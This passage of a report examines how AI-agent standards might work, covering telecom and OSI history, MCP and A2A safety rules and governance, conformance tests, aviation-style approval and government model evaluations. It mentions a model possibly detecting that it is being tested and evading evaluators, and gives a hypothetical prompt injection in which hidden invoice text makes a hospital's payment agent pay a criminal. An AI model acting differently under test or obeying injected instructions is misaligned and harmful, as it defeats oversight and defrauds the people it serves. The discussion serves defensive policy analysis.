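
Several pieces of the formal bodies' work from that period survived. Secure websites still use X.509 certificates, although the worldwide directory they were designed for never appeared. Large network operators use IS-IS, an OSI routing protocol that engineers adapted for internet traffic. 3GPP defines many of its radio messages in ASN.1, a notation from the same period. Engineers still talk about "layer 2" and "layer 3". Each met a need that the internet protocols had not met, and worked without the rest of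 OSI.

Taddei's comparison therefore supports a shared vocabulary and common formats more than a complete architecture for AI. Study Group 17 is exploring an OSI-like architecture, and ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* argues that experts should agree on a shared model before they write detailed standards, though it accepts that the OSI metaphor works only "to a certain degree". A shared vocabulary could be as useful as OSI's layer numbers, and a good format for agents' credentials could spread as X.509 did. A complete architecture would have to displace whatever developers had already built.

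At an event described in Web Summit Qatar's *AI, gen AI and the Agentic AI gold rush*, Taddei argued for standardising agents at the research stage, even at the risk of stifling innovation, because incompatible systems could waste billions of dollars. But OSI shows that starting early isn't enough if people adopt a simpler rival first.

### Do the conditions behind telecom standards hold for other agents?

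Telecom standards had unusually favourable conditions, and only some of them apply to general-purpose agents.

| What helped in telecoms | Position for general-purpose agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A phone is useless unless it follows the shared specifications | Agents need common formats to use other companies' tools, but work without following safety rules | For formats only |
| Operators can refuse equipment | Large customers and platforms can refuse an agent, but anyone can run one privately | Partly |
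| Operators need a licence | Banks and hospitals do too, but most agent developers don't | In regulated industries |
| Engineers can measure the requirements | Testers can check messages, but not good judgement on every possible task | For narrow tasks |
| A few companies supply most of the equipment | A few companies make the leading models, but thousands make tools | For models only |

Demand for interoperability is strong. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data, had more than 97 million software downloads a month in December 2025, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). By July 2026, the figure was close to half a billion. Many software downloads are automated, so this isn't a count of users, but it does show that developers will adopt a shared format without a law. They adopted this one because it saved them work. By contrast, a rule that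 an agent must stop and ask before deleting a customer's files creates work for developers, and an agent that breaks the rule can still connect to everything.

A mobile operator can keep a bad base station out of its network because nobody else can install one there. But anyone who downloads an open model such as Qwen can build an agent at home and give it a web browser without a buyer's approval. Large platforms do have some of an operator's power. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support MCP, and their developers could refuse to connect them to tools that failed a test.

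Governments' strongest power over telecom operators comes from licensing, because operators need radio spectrum that only the state can assign. The developer of a shopping agent needs no comparably scarce resource from the state, so governments lack that power over it. But the agent's user may need a licence. For example, a financial regulator could tell banks which records their agents must keep, just as a telecom regulator could require operators to report failed emergency calls.

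Measurement is the biggest obstacle. Telecom agents do a limited range of jobs, and even there Claude Code raised far more false alarms when customers worded their complaints vaguely. Outside telecoms, the same agent might both repair programs and draft contracts. A tester could set a pass mark for payments sent to the wrong account, but not for everything a general-purpose agent may do.

The number of suppliers depends on which part of the agent a standard covers. A small group of companies makes the leading AI models, as with network equipment, so a regulator could inspect them all. But by the end of 2025 there were 10,000 active MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. At one working day each, inspecting them would take one inspector about 45 years.

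The telecom model therefore fits best where a licensed company uses an agent for a narrow job with a measurable result, such as a bank using one to block suspicious payments. It is least suited to general-purpose agents that private individuals run.

### What MCP and A2A specify about safety

While the formal bodies were drafting standards, AI companies released working protocols. In 2024, Anthropic introduced MCP, which connects an application such as a chatbot to a server that offers data or tools. If a user asks the chatbot to move a meeting, the model picks the calendar server's editing tool, the application sends the request in MCP's format, and the server returns the result.

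The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires an application to get the user's explicit consent before using any tool. It also says the application should distrust a tool's description of itself unless the server is trusted. But the specification acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The consent screen is part of the application, and the server cannot detect whether anyone read it.

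The maintainers have been stricter about access. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes a rule that an application must check which login service issued a response before using that response to gain access. This closes a hole that let an attacker trick an application into mistaking one login service for another. Each request to a remote server must also carry the name of the tool in its header, so a company's gateway can block one tool without reading the rest of the message. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* warns that the July version shifts critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

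Standards for identifying agents are still unfinished. MCP's access rules assume that a person approves each connection in a browser, but agents increasingly run in the cloud while their users are away, and pass part of a job to other agents. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) made it a priority to give servers a standard way to recognise such agents. It proposes building on existing standards, including an IETF method that makes a stolen access token useless without its owner's cryptographic key.

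A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, is a protocol for communication between agents. An agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to reach it, and another agent reads the card and sends it a task. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations, and TM Forum's A2A-T adapts the protocol for telecoms. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* describes the first stable version, from March 2026, which has a command to cancel a task and a status for tasks that need further authorisation. Cancelling a task doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, and listing flight booking as a skill on a card is no evidence that the agent books the right flights.

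### Who steers the protocols

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A2A joined in August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls its budget and admits new projects, but each project makes its own technical decisions.

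Two lead maintainers make the final decisions about the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under its governance rules, either can veto the decisions of the six other core maintainers, and only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the rules. One, David Soria Parra, co-invented MCP at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, works there, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Other core maintainers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS. Seats belong to individuals, not their employers, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat.

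This arrangement is fast. MCP's maintainers published a major revision eight months after the previous one, while 3GPP needs about two years to take an addition to 5G from requirements to usable code. No minority of phone makers can delay a sentence in MCP's specification for months. But nobody can outvote MCP's lead maintainers, whereas a 3GPP member that objects can force a vote. Users who dislike a decision can copy the specification and develop their own version, but they would lose the connections that made MCP useful.

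Cihon complained in 2019 that the leading AI laboratories were missing from standards work. The laboratories now write standards, but in a forum they set up themselves. Cihon also suggested that developers might write some standards independently and later transfer them to an international body. MCP's developer instead transferred it to an open-source foundation. Cihon notes that groups that produce software standards have no experience of monitoring or enforcing them worldwide.

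### Tests for software libraries

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a conformance programme. Since the July release, most changes to the protocol have needed a matching test before they become final. This rule applies to behaviour that the other side of a connection can observe, such as a message or an error code, but exempts security recommendations about how developers should strengthen their own software.

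The programme mainly rates software development kits, the libraries that programmers use to add MCP to a product. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a library must pass every applicable test to reach the top tier and 80% of them to reach the second. The library's maintainers assess it first, and a working group then decides its tier. If a top-tier library keeps failing a test for four weeks, the group may demote it.

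This is better than O-RAN's scheme because each official library publishes its test results, whereas O-RAN's reports are mostly confidential, and because a rating can change within weeks. However, a library can fail one test in five and still be rated second-tier, whether the failed tests cover login checks or something trivial.

In September 2026, a session at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe (2026) introduced a hosted service for testing deployed applications and servers. A2A has a testing kit that checks whether its libraries work together. The only programme that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) has announced as a "certification" is for people. It launched in the same month and assesses how well developers understand MCP's design, security and use. A certified developer could still build a dangerous agent, and none of these programmes certifies what an agent decides to do.

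### How aviation approves a design

Aviation regulators start from the harm and work back to the design. Before an airliner enters service, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the rules it must meet and the evidence that will show it meets them. The manufacturer analyses how each system could fail. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The regulator approves the design and, separately, the factory's process for building it.

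Nobody could demonstrate that failure rate by flying. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers combine independent systems instead. If each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

(1/100,000) × (1/100,000) = 1 in 10 billion

The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If the second fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first does, both fail once in a million hours, which is 10,000 times as often as calculated. Two agents that run on the same language model could easily misread the same document in the same way, so using one to check the other may add much less safety than the calculation implies.

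After an aircraft enters service, airlines must report serious defects, and regulators can order a change to every aircraft of that type. Independent investigators examine accidents and serious incidents and publish the causes to prevent a repeat, not to assign blame. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why this oversight matters. Flight-control software acted on a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. It was doing what it was designed to do, so it could have passed a test against its specification. Investigators exposed the faulty design, but regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The American regulator had also left much of the original review to Boeing's own staff.

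### How governments evaluate frontier models

Government institutes use a different method for frontier models, the most capable AI models. In late 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers gave the institutes access voluntarily.

Evaluators choose a harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and build tasks that would show whether a model can cause it. They run the model on these tasks repeatedly with different instructions and tools, and look for ways around its safeguards. Unlike conformance testers, they do not need a list of permitted outputs before starting, and they may find a route to the harm that no specification mentioned. If they find nothing, the model may still be dangerous, especially if it detects that it is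 being tested.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to pay suppliers. A criminal emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay into a new bank account. The agent follows the instruction and sends a valid payment request.

| Failure | Conformance test | Aviation-style approval and investigation | Government evaluation of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment request has the wrong format | Catches it | Probably catches it | Doesn't look for it |
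| The model often obeys hidden instructions | Misses it unless the specification covers it | Catches it if reviewers demand evidence | Likely to catch it |
| The agent can change bank details and pay with no second check | Misses it | Catches it in the design review | Misses it, because the hospital set the permissions |
| The same rare mistake occurs at three hospitals | Misses it | Catches it through incident reports | Probably misses it |

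Neither alternative is easy to copy. Aviation regulators review a small number of designs that change slowly, and accidents are hard to hide. But an AI agent may change every few months, and a hospital might cover the loss from a stolen payment without reporting it. Incident reporting would probably transfer best, because it doesn't require anyone to define correct behaviour in advance. Government evaluation suits the few companies that make leading models, but it can't cover every set of tools and permissions their customers add.

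### Could certificates make things worse?

A certificate can increase harm even if certified agents make fewer mistakes, because staff may check them less carefully. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task in 1,000 and staff catch 90% of the mistakes, so one task in 10,000 causes harm. A certified agent makes half as many mistakes, one in 2,000 tasks. If staff trust the certificate and catch only half of its mistakes, one task in 4,000 causes harm, 2.5 times as many as before. Operators already showed similar overconfidence in the survey by TM Forum and IBM, where far more trusted their AI than could give an outsider evidence to justify that trust.

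Certificates can also protect large companies from competition. If an agent certificate cost $100,000, the upper range of what one site could pay for ISO 14001, the expense would be negligible for Google but would take a tenth of a start-up's $1 million in sales. The start-up would pay again whenever a major update required a new test. Large companies would also have more staff on the committee that decided what the test contained.

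These objections are serious for a certificate that claims an agent is safe, but less so for narrower standards covering identity, logs and revocation (withdrawing an agent's access). A court, an insurer or an aviation-style investigator would need to know which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. If every company recorded this differently, an investigator following one payment through four companies' agents would have to reconcile four kinds of log. Open formats can also help small companies. In *AI agent libraries risk becoming telecom's new OSS trap*, Daws (2026) says the danger of lock-in for operators lies in the shared connection between agents, not in the model underneath.

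The history of X.509, the standard format for website certificates, supports both sides of this argument. In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, to create more than 500 false certificates. Attackers used one of them, for Google, to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar had passed audits against an ETSI standard, so the audits had given false confidence. But every browser could read the shared format and identify a certificate's issuer, so browser makers were able to block DigiNotar by removing it from their lists of trusted issuers. The company was bankrupt within weeks.

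Withdrawing a single certificate has worked less well, because browsers often skipped the check when it was slow or failed. The industry is therefore shortening certificates' lives, to a maximum of 47 days by 2029, so that a bad one soon expires. Agents could use the same method, with permissions that last for one task. To stop an agent sooner, a regulator or the agent's developer would need every service the agent used to recognise it and refuse its requests. MCP's maintainers are still working on a standard way for services to recognise agents.
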